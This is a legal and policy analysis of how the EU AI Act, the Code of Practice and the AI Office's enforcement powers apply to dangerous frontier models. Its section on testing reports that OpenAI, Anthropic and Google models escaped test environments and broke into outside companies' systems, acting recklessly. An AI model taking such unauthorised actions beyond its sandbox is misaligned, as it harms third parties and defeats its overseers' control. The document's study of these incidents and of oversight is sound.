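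The Code does limit what the new version may contain, since a Framework must be at least "state-of-the-art". METR quotes the Code's definition of that term as the forefront of research, governance and technology "that goes beyond best practice". A company that dropped a safeguard its rivals kept would have trouble meeting this standard. If all of them dropped it, the AI Office could still point to research showing that the safeguard was feasible and worked, so the standard need not fall to match industry practice. But the standard is vague, and better suited to judging whether a company's methods are up to date than whether its limit is too high.

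The duty to hold a model back is in the Code, so a company can't remove it by updating its Framework. It can only change the criteria that trigger the duty.

The companies set their own deadlines for publishing changes to their frameworks. Anthropic publishes changes to its policy on or before the day they take effect. OpenAI promises to publish material updates to its *Frontier Governance Framework*, with justifications, within 30 days, so the public may learn of a change weeks after the AI Office does.

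*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that some commitments appear to have weakened over time "without clear justification". Anthropic's changelog shows that even explained changes can lower a standard. In October 2024 the company dropped a fixed sixfold safety buffer between its models and the next threshold, because the science of evaluation was too immature to determine how large a buffer should be. In May 2025 it stopped requiring protection against sophisticated insiders at its current security level, reasoning that the threats it had in mind did not depend on such insiders.

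Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described itself as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risks below acceptable levels. The most important weakening of these frameworks came on 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 removed that language.

Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if one careful developer paused while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It said this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for. Williams and Freund report another reason in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI. The old policy required a very burdensome response at each new threshold, which gave Anthropic an incentive not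 to declare that a model had reached one.

Williams and Freund also point out that the old promise was always conditional. A footnote in the first version, from 2023, let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". The second version widened this to any case in which another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

Their first reaction to the change was "rather negative", because it makes the release of a model with unacceptable risks more likely and other companies may use it as an excuse. They later viewed it more favourably because they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. But they think a company that blames a collective problem should press for rules to solve it. Anthropic has since asked for a law that would let governments block dangerous releases, according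 to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

Anthropic's argument is a fair objection to pausing alone, but it is weaker for a company that has signed the Code. OpenAI and Google appear to have made the same promise under Measure 4.2, so Anthropic would not be the only company bound to hold back. The argument still has some force because the companies' criteria differ and some large developers never signed. The worry about incentives applies fully to the Code, because a signatory that admits a model has reached a higher tier must have the safeguards for that tier, which gives it a reason to conclude that the model has not reached it.

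Google DeepMind strengthened its framework in April 2026 with version 3.1, which added "tracked capability levels". These trigger an assessment and proportionate safeguards when a risk is significant but not yet severe, and one of them covers models that might evade basic human oversight. The company also raised the recommended protection against theft for models with dangerous misuse capabilities. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* explains that the new standard adds measures against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. Anthropic, by contrast, had relaxed its own requirement on insiders a year earlier.

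Google DeepMind could reverse this improvement, since it calls these security levels recommendations and may lower them if, for example, comparable public models have weaker protection. It argues that such measures do society little good unless the whole industry adopts them.

### A model with limited access

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is the clearest case of a company limiting a model that could be dangerous. The Next Web reports that Anthropic said the model had found thousands of severe vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser, and cited this as evidence that the danger from such models is not hypothetical. The company gave access to the launch partners of Project Glasswing, a defensive security programme, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use the model to find flaws in their own systems and in open-source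 software.

Anthropic described the restriction by organisation and purpose, not by country. Companies outside the programme had no access, whether or not they were in the EU. Any partner in the EU would matter legally, because supplying a model to even a few commercial customers there can count as making it available on the market.

The thresholds in Anthropic's voluntary policy do not explain the restriction. They cover chemical and biological weapons, AI systems that might sabotage their users, and automated research, but not cyber offence. The policy listed cyber offence as a capability under assessment until the revision of February 2026. The Frontier Compliance Framework does cover it. Anthropic's most visible act of caution therefore concerned a risk for which its voluntary policy sets no threshold and makes no commitment to delay.

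## Models in internal use, in testing, or withheld only from the EU

A company that decides not to release a model in the EU can still use it internally, connect it to tools in testing, and offer it to customers elsewhere. How far EU rules apply to these activities depends on a few terms from product law.

| Term | Meaning | Applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Making available on the market | Supplying something for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, for money or free | AI systems and models |
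| Placing on the market | Making something available there for the first time | AI systems and models |
| Putting into service | Supplying something for first use directly to the organisation that will use it, or for the supplier's own use in the EU | AI systems only |
| Use | No definition in the Act; in the Code, use "by the Signatory or other actors" | Models, under the Code |

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a provider can place a model on the market without selling it, by offering it in the EU through a programming interface, uploading it to a public repository, copying it onto a customer's computers or building it into a chatbot.

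### Models used only inside the company

Developers often use their best models internally before anyone else has access. GPT-4, for example, was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release (Pistillo, 2025, *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*). Some of the worst risks could arise at this stage. A company might have a model write code for its successor, and if the model evaded its overseers or a thief copied it, it could cause harm even if no customer had access.

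Pistillo, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, considers it an open question whether the Act covers internal use, but California's law on frontier AI expressly requires large developers to manage catastrophic risk from using their own models.

The case against coverage starts from Article 2(1)(a). The Act applies to companies that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, but for general-purpose models the article mentions only placing on the market. Putting into service includes a company's own use, so the legislators appear to have left out a company's own use of models. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models in research, development or prototyping before release. In ordinary language, a company that drafts its emails with its own model hasn't placed that model on the market.

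Pistillo describes two ways around this. One is to read "making available" broadly, since supply can be free and the EU's deforestation regulation counts use in a trader's own business as commercial activity. But "placing on the market" would then cover almost everything that "putting into service" covers, and the Act would hardly need both terms. Pistillo accepts that this overlap may be a reason to reject the broad reading.

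The better argument is that engineers rarely use a model on its own. They use it inside a coding tool or an agent with access to files and computers, which is an AI system under the Act. A company that gives such a tool to its staff in the EU arguably puts it into service. Under Recital 97, a provider that builds its own model into a system and puts that system into service should count as having placed the model on the market. The duties for models, including those in Article 55, would then apply.

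The recital makes an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. But it adds that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". The European Commission's Q&A *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) took the two sentences together to mean that a systemic-risk model could not benefit from the exception.

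The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 are less clear. Their examples of placing on the market include internal use in processes that are essential for a product or service, or that affect the rights of people in the EU, but they do not mention systemic-risk models separately. The list is not exhaustive, so the Commission hasn't abandoned its earlier view, but a company could point to the omission. It could also object that a recital can't extend an article that mentions only placing on the market.

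Even the narrower test could cover a lot of internal use. If engineers rely on an unreleased model to write the software behind the company's chatbot, the model is arguably essential for providing a product. It would be hard to argue this for a model that only summarises staff meetings.

Two research exemptions complicate the question further. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on a model before its provider places it on the market or puts it into service.

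A company might argue that Article 2(6) exempts a model that automates its AI research. Pistillo thinks the exemption is narrower, because recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research, which the Act still covers once the company deploys the system. He suggests separating the two by the scale and purpose of the work, criteria he borrows from REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation. Training a small model to have a hidden objective, to study whether auditors find it, would be scientific research, but using a model to improve the training of a company's next commercial model would not.

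Neither criterion is precise. Pistillo points out that the Large Hadron Collider is both enormous and scientific, and EU data protection law understands scientific research broadly enough to include privately funded work. A new training method can be a scientific discovery one year and part of a product the next. The sole-purpose requirement is a more useful limit, because a general-purpose model that the company also uses for ordinary coding, or plans to sell, doesn't have research as its sole purpose.

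Pistillo reads the exemption in Article 2(8) as ending as soon as a company puts a system to work internally. This makes the articles consistent, but the exemption then depends on when testing ends, which can be unclear because companies often test a model by letting their staff use it.

Whether the Act covers internal use also depends on where the model and its output are used. The Act probably covers a systemic-risk model that staff in the EU, such as those in a Paris office, use in a working tool, although the argument relies heavily on a recital. If only staff in California use the tool, the company could still come under Article 2(1)(c), which covers foreign companies whose AI system produces output that is used in the EU, such as research results sent to Paris. The Act probably does not cover a model if both the model and everything it produces stay in California.

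The Code is clearer for signatories. Measure 4.2 makes acceptable risk a condition for developing and using a model, as well as for supplying it. According to the Future of Life Institute's copy of Measure 1.1, a signatory must take into account the models it is developing or using when it writes its Framework. The Code also lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk, and developers are the most obvious users of that ability.

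But the Code ties the full assessment and the Model Report to release, so a model that never leaves the company may undergo only the lighter tests, and the AI Office may never receive a report on it. A signatory could also argue that, because the Code is a way of complying with the Act, signing it involves no promises about models the Act does not cover.

### Models that cause harm during testing

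In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) reports that OpenAI also informed the AI Office.

Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had gained "unauthorised access" to three outside organisations (Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). By early September it had disclosed four incidents of this kind. In its assessment that month, Anthropic explained that it had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the tests to the internet. It judged that the models had acted recklessly and had discounted evidence that the systems were real. Google announced a similar case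 in September, in which a Gemini model entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test (Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

The Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information and is reportedly preparing formal proceedings, but it is disputed whether the Act applies when models escape from testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the cases as a test of this question.

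Lawyers who think the Act does not cover these models rely on the research exemption in Article 2(8), which refers to "any" testing before release. A cybersecurity evaluation in a company's own laboratory is a clear example of such testing. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation" built around placing on the market and putting into service. He added that experts had not agreed on how far the AI Office could use its powers before a model's release.

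The Commission takes a wider view. It told Soares that a provider's duties run from the start of a model's large pre-training run (the main stage of training, on a very large amount of data) until the model is retired. Article 55 also requires providers to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's development. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report in which people familiar with the matter suggested that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

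The Commission can't override Article 2(8) by describing the lifecycle broadly in its guidelines. One way to reconcile the two is to read the duties as covering a model's development only if the company eventually releases it. A company that releases a model without having assessed the dangers of testing it would then be in breach from the day of release. This reading fits the text reasonably well, but the Act would not cover a model too dangerous ever to release, however much damage it did in the laboratory.

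The exemption is weaker if a version of the model was already on the market. In its guidelines, the European Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model. If a company released one version in the spring and tested a more capable version in the summer, the Commission could argue that the model was already on the market when the test went wrong. How an incident is classified may therefore depend on which pre-training run the tested model came from. The company would reply that the guidelines are not binding and that a much more capable version is a new model in any ordinary sense.

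Article 2(8) also does not exempt testing "in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data. A test in which a model accidentally escapes a simulation and breaks into a real company's computers doesn't fit that definition well, although it has in one sense moved into the real world.

**Reporting.** A company may have to report an incident even if the test broke no rule. Article 55(1)(c) requires providers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents, and does not expressly limit this duty to incidents involving released models. Bastians and Herbosch argue that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident under the Act, but that future incidents may not be reportable.

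"Serious incident" mostly refers to specific kinds of harm, such as death, serious damage to property or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A model that breaks into a company's systems and then leaves may cause none of these. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches "related to the model or its physical infrastructure". That wording clearly covers an attack on the developer's own servers. It is less clear whether it also covers an attack by the model on somebody else's servers, though such a breach is plainly related to the model.

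OpenAI did not report an earlier incident in May, in which its models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. Soares writes that the Act required a report and that the Commission has acknowledged it is missing. If the Commission maintains that the report was required, it can't also accept that Article 2(8) exempts all testing from the Act.

The Commission has an easier argument against companies that signed the Code, including OpenAI and Anthropic. In the Code's recitals, signatories recognise that they should manage systemic risk throughout a model's lifecycle, including development before release. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that regulators could examine whether companies had kept the Code's commitments, such as reassessing risks after serious incidents. That would avoid much of the dispute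 about the exemption, but a fine would still require a breach of the Act. Signatories also recognise that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, so a company takes less risk by reporting a doubtful case.

Other laws apply whether or not the Act does. Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against its will. Gori asks whether that argument should be enough for an AI developer, or whether regulators should look at what the company did to prevent the escape. For a model under test, looking at the company's precautions makes more sense, because the developer is responsible for containing the model and nobody outside the company can do it.

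### Models offered elsewhere but not in the EU

A company that can't show that a model's risks are acceptable may keep it off the EU market and sell it elsewhere. The Act's duties on release then do not apply.

Suppose an American developer supplies a model to a Canadian company, which builds it into an app and sells the app in Germany. Under the guidelines, the model reaches the EU market with the app, and the American developer is its provider unless it has excluded the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way". If it has done so, the Canadian company becomes the provider and would have to assess and mitigate systemic risk in a model that it did not train and may not be able to examine.

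Companies have withheld products from the EU before, though not because they had judged the systemic risk unacceptable. OpenAI released its video generator Sora in the United States and many other countries in December 2024, but not in the EU until the end of February 2025. Meta released Llama 3.2, a family of downloadable models, in September 2024 under a licence that gave individuals living in the EU and companies based there no rights to the versions that process images. Meta had complained of an unpredictable regulatory environment in Europe, and its main concern was data protection law.

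Meta's terms still allowed people in the EU to use products that other companies had built with these models. Under the guidelines the Commission published ten months later, that would probably not count as a clear exclusion, because a developer must also exclude integration into systems meant for the EU.

Withholding a model from the EU does little to reduce the risks the Act calls systemic. A criminal in another country can use the model to attack a hospital in Spain, and a pandemic that starts elsewhere will reach Europe. A model that escapes human control can cause harm in the EU wherever the company sold it. The definition of systemic risk covers such effects on the EU, but the duties depend on where a company supplies the model.

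Withholding a model only from the EU might even make Europe less safe against cyberattacks, since attackers elsewhere would have the model and security teams in the EU would not. The rule could still improve safety indirectly, because a company that wants to sell in the EU's large market may develop better safeguards and then use them everywhere. That incentive is weaker if good safeguards would take years to develop, since the company could earn money elsewhere in the meantime.

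The Code's wording appears to go further than the Act. Signatories promise not to use a model unless its risks are acceptable. This promise has no geographical limit, and "use" includes use by other actors. Read literally, it bars a signatory from supplying a model to American customers after failing to find its risks acceptable. This reading is doubtful, because the Code helps providers comply with an EU law that doesn't regulate sales in America. It is more convincing if the same model is also on sale in the EU in a restricted form, because the company must then assess the model's risks to the EU, including those from its use abroad.

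### Models whose weights anyone can download

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model without the developer. Under the guidelines, uploading a model for download on the EU market counts as placing it on the market. The Act exempts open-source providers from some documentation duties unless their model has systemic risk. Article 55 and the Code therefore apply to a downloadable model with systemic risk as they do to one a company runs on its own servers.

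Withdrawing a model after something goes wrong means that the provider takes down its own copy and stops supplying the model. Businesses in the EU would probably stop using it, and most people wouldn't search for another copy. But anyone who has already downloaded the model can keep it and share it. Criminals are the least likely to delete their copies, so withdrawal is least effective against the most dangerous users.

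Recall requires the provider to take a model back or disable it, but a provider normally has no technical means of disabling a copy on somebody else's computer. It can ask hosting websites to remove the model and users to delete it, though it cannot check whether they have. In practice, an order to recall a model that others have downloaded would require the provider only to make these requests.

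People can also modify a downloaded model. Under the Commission's indicative test, they become its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, which is more than 10^25 operations for a model trained with 3 × 10^25. Removing a model's safeguards through further training takes a tiny fraction of that, so a person who does it would normally have no duties under Article 55.

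The original provider therefore has to allow for such changes in its own assessment. The European Commission's reason for the one-third threshold supports this. The Commission considers that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how larger modifications will change the systemic risk, which implies that a provider can often foresee the effect of smaller ones. Removing the safeguards with little compute is among the easiest changes to foresee.

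Before release, the provider should therefore test the model as if it had no safeguards and let testers retrain it as an attacker would. It can't count on monitoring customers or banning persistent attackers, which may be a large part of the case for releasing a hosted model. Its determination that the risk is acceptable has to remain valid for as long as copies exist, whereas the provider of a hosted model can correct a mistake by switching the model off.

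A low yearly risk adds up over time. If there were, say, a 5% chance each year that somebody discovers a technique that makes a particular model dangerous, the chance over five years would be about 23%. A company that hosts the model can respond within days, but a company that has published the weights can't respond effectively. The safety margin that the Code requires for later gains in capability should therefore be much larger for a downloadable model.

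The danger of a downloadable model may decline with age, because after five years defenders may have much better tools and criminals may have stronger models to choose from. That is a good reason not to treat every such model as a permanent threat. The argument is weaker for biological weapons, where defences such as vaccines take a long time to develop. It also relies on a forecast, and the provider can't undo the release if the forecast is wrong.

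A cautious provider could first offer the model on its own servers, watch how people try to misuse it, and publish the weights only if the risk still looks acceptable without any safeguards. If that evidence is inconclusive, the provider can continue to host the model, provided its safeguards make the risk of hosting it acceptable.

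## What the AI Office can do about such a model

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had formal powers to act against a provider that releases a model without good evidence that it is safe enough. Article 88, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 88 Enforcement of the obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024), gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce Chapter V and requires it to entrust this work to the AI Office. Under that chapter, a national authority that is worried about a model can only ask the Commission to act.

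The powers are in Articles 90 to 94 and Article 101 of the AI Act. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed procedure. The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

### How a case can start

One starting point is a "qualified alert" from the Scientific Panel that advises the AI Office. According to the European Commission's *Article 90* page, the panel may send an alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk class. The alert must state the facts and the panel's reasons. After informing the AI Board, the Commission may use its other powers, but it doesn't have to. An alert places no duty on the provider, so Article 90 has no sanction and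 gives the provider no right to reply.

The AI Office can also act without an alert. Companies that build on a model may complain about its provider under Article 89(2), though they may hesitate to accuse a supplier they depend on. For this reason, Uuk (2026) asked the Commission to keep complainants' identities confidential in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*. The final rules protect confidential information in general but do not mention complainants' identities.

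Most cases will probably begin informally. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* (2026) describes "technical compliance dialogues" with providers as the AI Office's first tool of choice, with formal powers available if the dialogues are not enough.

### Documents and access to the model

The easiest formal power to use is the request for information. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the Commission may ask for the documentation a provider has drawn up under Articles 53 and 55, and for any other information it needs to assess compliance, without suspecting a breach. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The provider must reply, and remains responsible for the content even if its lawyers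 reply for it.

The AI Office has a reason to send a formal request under Article 91 even for test results that a signatory has already put in its Model Report. The fines for misleading information clearly cover the answer to such a request, but it is unclear whether they cover a report that a company sends under the Code.

The AI Office can evaluate the model, after consulting the Board, on either of two grounds listed on the European Commission's *Article 92* page. It may check a provider's compliance if the information obtained under Article 91 is insufficient, or investigate the systemic risks of a model classified as posing them, "in particular" after an alert. The second ground does not require the AI Office to request documents first.

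The Commission can demand access to the model through a programming interface or by "further appropriate technical means", including source code. Under the procedural rules, access may extend to the model's weights, the computers that host it and any level of access the provider's own employees have. It must be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives, and the provider must not impede the evaluation with technical constraints. CCIA Europe's *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026), a technology industry association's response to the draft rules, argued that access should be a last resort. Article 92 supports that position for compliance checks, but not for investigations of systemic risk.

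The Commission may also require the provider to switch off logs that would record the evaluation. Uuk welcomed this because a provider that watched the tests could adapt the model to them. CCIA Europe objected that logs are part of the cybersecurity that Article 55 requires. Both concerns are reasonable, and an outsider with access to a model's weights is a security risk. The final rules allow logs to be disabled only as far as needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation, which leaves room for a compromise such as testing in a controlled environment.

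For a model like M in the invented example, evaluators would need a version with safeguards, to test whether fewer than 1 in 1,000 attacks succeed, and a version without them, to find out how dangerous a successful attack would be. Uuk asked the Commission to guarantee access to both. The final rules do not mention versions without safeguards, but a provider's own safety staff normally have one, so employee-level access should include it.

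The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. Uuk criticised the March 2026 draft rules for not requiring a declaration of conflicts of interest, and CCIA Europe criticised them for giving providers no way to object to an expert. The final rules include a declaration of interest and let providers submit reasoned observations. They do not set a minimum length for an evaluation, although Uuk had warned that short access leads to superficial testing.

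A business association quoted in PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026) complained that the draft rules gave providers no way to contest the terms of access before complying. The final rules do not provide one either. A provider that thinks a demand is excessive has to negotiate, go to court, or refuse and risk a fine.

### Which measures the Commission can request

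Article 93 comes closest to a power to stop a model. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission may, "where necessary and appropriate", request a provider to:

- (a) take appropriate measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54;
- (b) put mitigation measures in place, if the AI Office's evaluation of the model has led to "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk in the EU;
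- (c) restrict the supply of the model, withdraw it or recall it.

The word "request" sounds optional, but the Commission can fine a provider that does not comply.

**Compliance measures.** Point (a) covers only the articles on documentation, copyright and authorised representatives, not Article 55, which contains the main duties specific to systemic-risk models. The Commission can therefore use point (a) to make a provider complete its technical documentation, but apparently not to make it redo a poor risk assessment or protect its model better against theft.

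The omission of Article 55 from point (a) may be deliberate, because the legislators dealt with systemic risk in point (b) and set a higher threshold there. But point (b) only covers mitigation, so neither point covers a failure to assess risk. Recital 164 refers more broadly to enforcing "the obligations" through requests for measures, but it can't add Article 55 to the list in point (a). The Commission can still fine a provider for infringing Article 55, and the prospect of a fine may persuade the provider to repeat the assessment.

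**Mitigation measures.** Point (b) applies only if an evaluation has produced a "serious and substantiated" concern, a phrase the Act does not define. A concern is ordinarily less than a finding, so the Commission would not have to prove that a model will probably cause a disaster. It would need specific evidence about this model, and the possible harm would have to be grave.

In the invented example, P's result of two successful attacks in 3,000 would be weak evidence for the AI Office's concern, because the observed rate is below P's limit. Suppose the AI Office's experts then made 3,000 attempts and succeeded 20 times, a rate of 0.67%. By the same 5% standard as before, the true rate would be at least 0.44%, more than four times P's limit. The AI Office would also need evidence that M gives attackers substantial help once they get past the safeguards. With both, its concern would be well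 substantiated.

A harder question is whether missing evidence can substantiate a concern. If P accepts that M is dangerous without safeguards and cannot show that the safeguards hold, the AI Office has a good argument that these two facts together are enough. The argument is much weaker if nobody knows whether M is dangerous without safeguards.

Under Article 92, the Commission "may" request access to a model, so experts could arguably evaluate it without access, using the provider's own test data. That would be quicker, but a court might find the evaluation too weak to justify an expensive measure.

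**Restriction, withdrawal and recall.** Point (c) has no condition of its own. Read literally, it lets the Commission request that a provider withdraw a model without any evaluation, although the Commission needs one before it can request a mitigation such as a better filter. WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog, describes these measures as available "in serious cases", but those words are not in the Act's article.

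Point (c) is best read literally, without the condition in point (b). The legislators attached that condition to point (b) only, and recital 164 mentions withdrawal as a way of enforcing the obligations generally. Making the harshest measure the easiest to obtain may seem strange, but it can be useful. A provider's own Model Report might show that a model exceeds its limit, and an evaluation would then only cause delay.

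The Commission would still have to show that withdrawal was necessary and appropriate. If restricting M to vetted customers would be enough, a request to withdraw it would be disproportionate. So in practice the Commission would usually need evidence at least as strong as for point (b), whether or not it came from an evaluation. Point (c) covers only supply, so the Commission can't use it to stop P from training M further or using M internally.

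### Structured dialogue and binding commitments

The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with a provider before it requests information, access or measures. The dialogue is optional, and the Act sets no agenda or time limit for it. A dialogue about access would cover the provider's internal testing and safeguards. Under the procedural rules, an invitation to a dialogue restarts the five-year period within which the Commission can impose a fine.

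During a dialogue about measures, the provider of a systemic-risk model can offer commitments to reduce the risk. The Commission may make them binding by decision and declare that there are no further grounds for action. As Christoph points out, this closely resembles an EU competition law procedure in which companies offer remedies and the authority closes the case without finding an infringement.

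In the invented example, P might offer to supply M only to 50 vetted security companies until M has undergone 3,000 new tests without a successful attack. P would avoid a public finding against it, and the AI Office would get a restriction within weeks without having to prove anything. The danger is that P's promise could be vague. Article 93 requires only that the measures "address" a systemic risk, so the Commission could accept commitments that leave more risk than P's own criteria allow. P would still have to meet those criteria because it signed the Code.

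It is also uncertain what happens if P breaks a binding commitment. Article 101 provides for fines for ignoring a measure "requested" under Article 93, but a commitment that P offered is not obviously a requested measure. For AI systems, the 2026 amendment made breach of a binding commitment a separate ground for a fine (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 75c AI Act Non-compliance, fines and periodic penalty payments*), but that article does not apply to models. Under the procedural rules, the Commission may reopen closed proceedings if a provider breaks its commitments, but it would then have to rely on the original infringement.

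### Who has to prove what

Before release, a signatory has to justify to the AI Office its conclusion that a model's risks are acceptable. If the Commission wants to remove the model from the market after release, most of the burden of proof shifts to the Commission.

| Decision | What somebody must show |
|---|---|
| Release under the Code | The provider must justify that every systemic risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable |
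| Request for information | The Commission must need the information to assess compliance |
| Evaluation | The AI Office must have insufficient information, or systemic risks to investigate |
| Mitigation measures | The Commission must have a serious and substantiated concern from an evaluation |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall | The Commission must show that the measure is necessary and appropriate |
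| Fine | The Commission must establish an infringement, committed intentionally or negligently |

This matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. With two successful attacks in 3,000, P cannot show that M is within its limit, but the Commission cannot show that M is over it either. Under the Code, P should not release M. If P releases it anyway, the Commission cannot order a new safeguard just because P lacks proof, and has to gather evidence of its own.

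The Commission could instead argue that P's assessment was inadequate. Article 55, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (2024), requires providers to "assess" systemic risks as well as mitigate them, and to evaluate models by methods that reflect the state of the art. The Commission would show a breach by comparing what P did with what good practice required, without having to show that M is dangerous. Most of the evidence would be in P's files, which the Commission can obtain under Article 91.

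That would work well against a company that ran 50 tests and declared its model safe. It would work badly against P, which tested M properly and got an unclear answer, because P's fault was deciding to release M anyway. To fine P for that decision, the Commission would have to argue that P's mitigation was inadequate, which would raise the dispute over how much mitigation Article 55 requires. The Commission's best evidence would be P's own limit.

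A company that avoids difficult tests gains an advantage over one that tests carefully, because it leaves less evidence of danger that others can use against it. The AI Office can reduce this advantage by treating weak testing as an infringement in itself.

### Procedural rights and urgent measures

Article 94 gives model providers the rights that companies have under the EU's general regulation on market surveillance. *Article 18 Procedural rights of economic operators* (2019) sets out these rights. The authority must state the exact grounds for a measure, communicate it without delay, and inform the company of its remedies and their time limits. The company must have at least 10 working days to comment beforehand, unless the measure is too urgent to wait.

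A provider facing a fine has more extensive rights. The Commission must send it preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to respond in writing, up from 14 in the draft. CCIA Europe had asked for four weeks, and up to two months in complex cases. The provider can ask for more time. Its response may not exceed 50 pages, excluding annexes of evidence.

After receiving the findings, the provider can see the documents cited in them, with business secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and experts can normally see the whole file without redactions, except for the authorities' internal documents and correspondence.

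These rights to see the file apply only in proceedings for a fine. Withdrawing a model would cost many providers far more than a fine, but a provider that faces a request to withdraw its model has to rely on Article 94 and the general right of access to one's file in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights.

The procedural rules let the Commission order interim measures, which can include keeping a model off the market, if the case is urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission must also make a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence points to one at first sight. It must order the measures before it opens proceedings for a fine.

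Interim measures are the Commission's fastest power and the one with the weakest legal basis. Nothing in the Act expressly provides for them against models. CCIA Europe argued that the Act grants such powers only for AI systems, and that an implementing regulation can't extend the law it implements. The Commission adopted its rules on interim measures under Articles 92(6) and 101(6), which authorise it to set detailed arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings that may end in a fine. Ordering a model off the market arguably goes beyond such arrangements.

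The Commission's best reply is that Article 93(1)(c) already lets it request, without an evaluation, that a provider restrict or withdraw a model, so an interim measure would only be a provisional use of an existing power. But if that is right, the Commission hardly needs the new rule, since the urgency exception in Article 94 already lets it skip the prior hearing. It would be safer to base an emergency order on both Article 93 and the new rule. The Commission could then clearly fine a provider for disobeying the order, which is less certain under the new rule alone because Article 101 does not list interim measures among the grounds for a fine.

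Uuk supported the power but called the rule that it can be used only before proceedings open "an arbitrary constraint". This restriction does little practical harm if Article 93 remains available during proceedings, as its wording suggests. CCIA Europe complained that providers had no right to be heard. Article 94 partly addresses this, but its exception for urgent cases uses nearly the same grounds as the rule on interim measures, so a provider that receives an urgent order will usually be heard afterwards.

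### The maximum fine

The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher. On the European Commission's *Article 101* page, this ceiling applies to all four grounds:

- infringing the relevant provisions of the Act;
- failing to answer a request for information, or supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information;
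- failing to comply with a measure requested under Article 93;
- failing to give access to a model for an evaluation.

Christoph reports a lower ceiling of 1% or EUR 7.5 million for refusing information or access, but Article 101 contains no such tier. The figures match Article 99(5), which covers misleading information in cases about AI systems. In the invented example, Provider P has a yearly turnover of EUR 20 billion, so it risks a fine of up to EUR 600 million for refusing access to M. Under the lower tier, the maximum would be only EUR 200 million. The fixed amount of EUR 15 million sets the ceiling only for providers with a turnover below EUR 500 million.

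When setting a fine, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, as well as any commitments the provider made under Article 93 or in a code of practice. The Act does not specify whether these commitments count in the provider's favour. A company that signed the Code and mostly followed it would expect a smaller fine, but if it broke the Code's central promise, its signature might count against it, because it had accepted in writing that it should not proceed.

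It is unclear whether EUR 600 million is the limit for all of P's conduct. If P infringed Article 55 by releasing M and later ignored a request to withdraw it, the Commission could argue that these were two infringements, each with its own limit. P would reply that both concern the same release and that the total fine must be proportionate.

The Commission has five years to impose a fine. For a continuing infringement, the period starts when the infringement ends. Each investigative step restarts the period, up to a total of ten years, and court proceedings suspend it.

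### Powers that the Digital Services Act has and the AI Act lacks

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, is the closest comparison, because the Commission also enforces it directly against very large companies. Neither law requires the Commission's approval before a company launches a service or a model. Platforms usually cause harm gradually, so the Commission can correct the harm afterwards, but a dangerous model can do irreversible damage in its first weeks. If the model's weights can be downloaded, any action by the AI Office may come too late.

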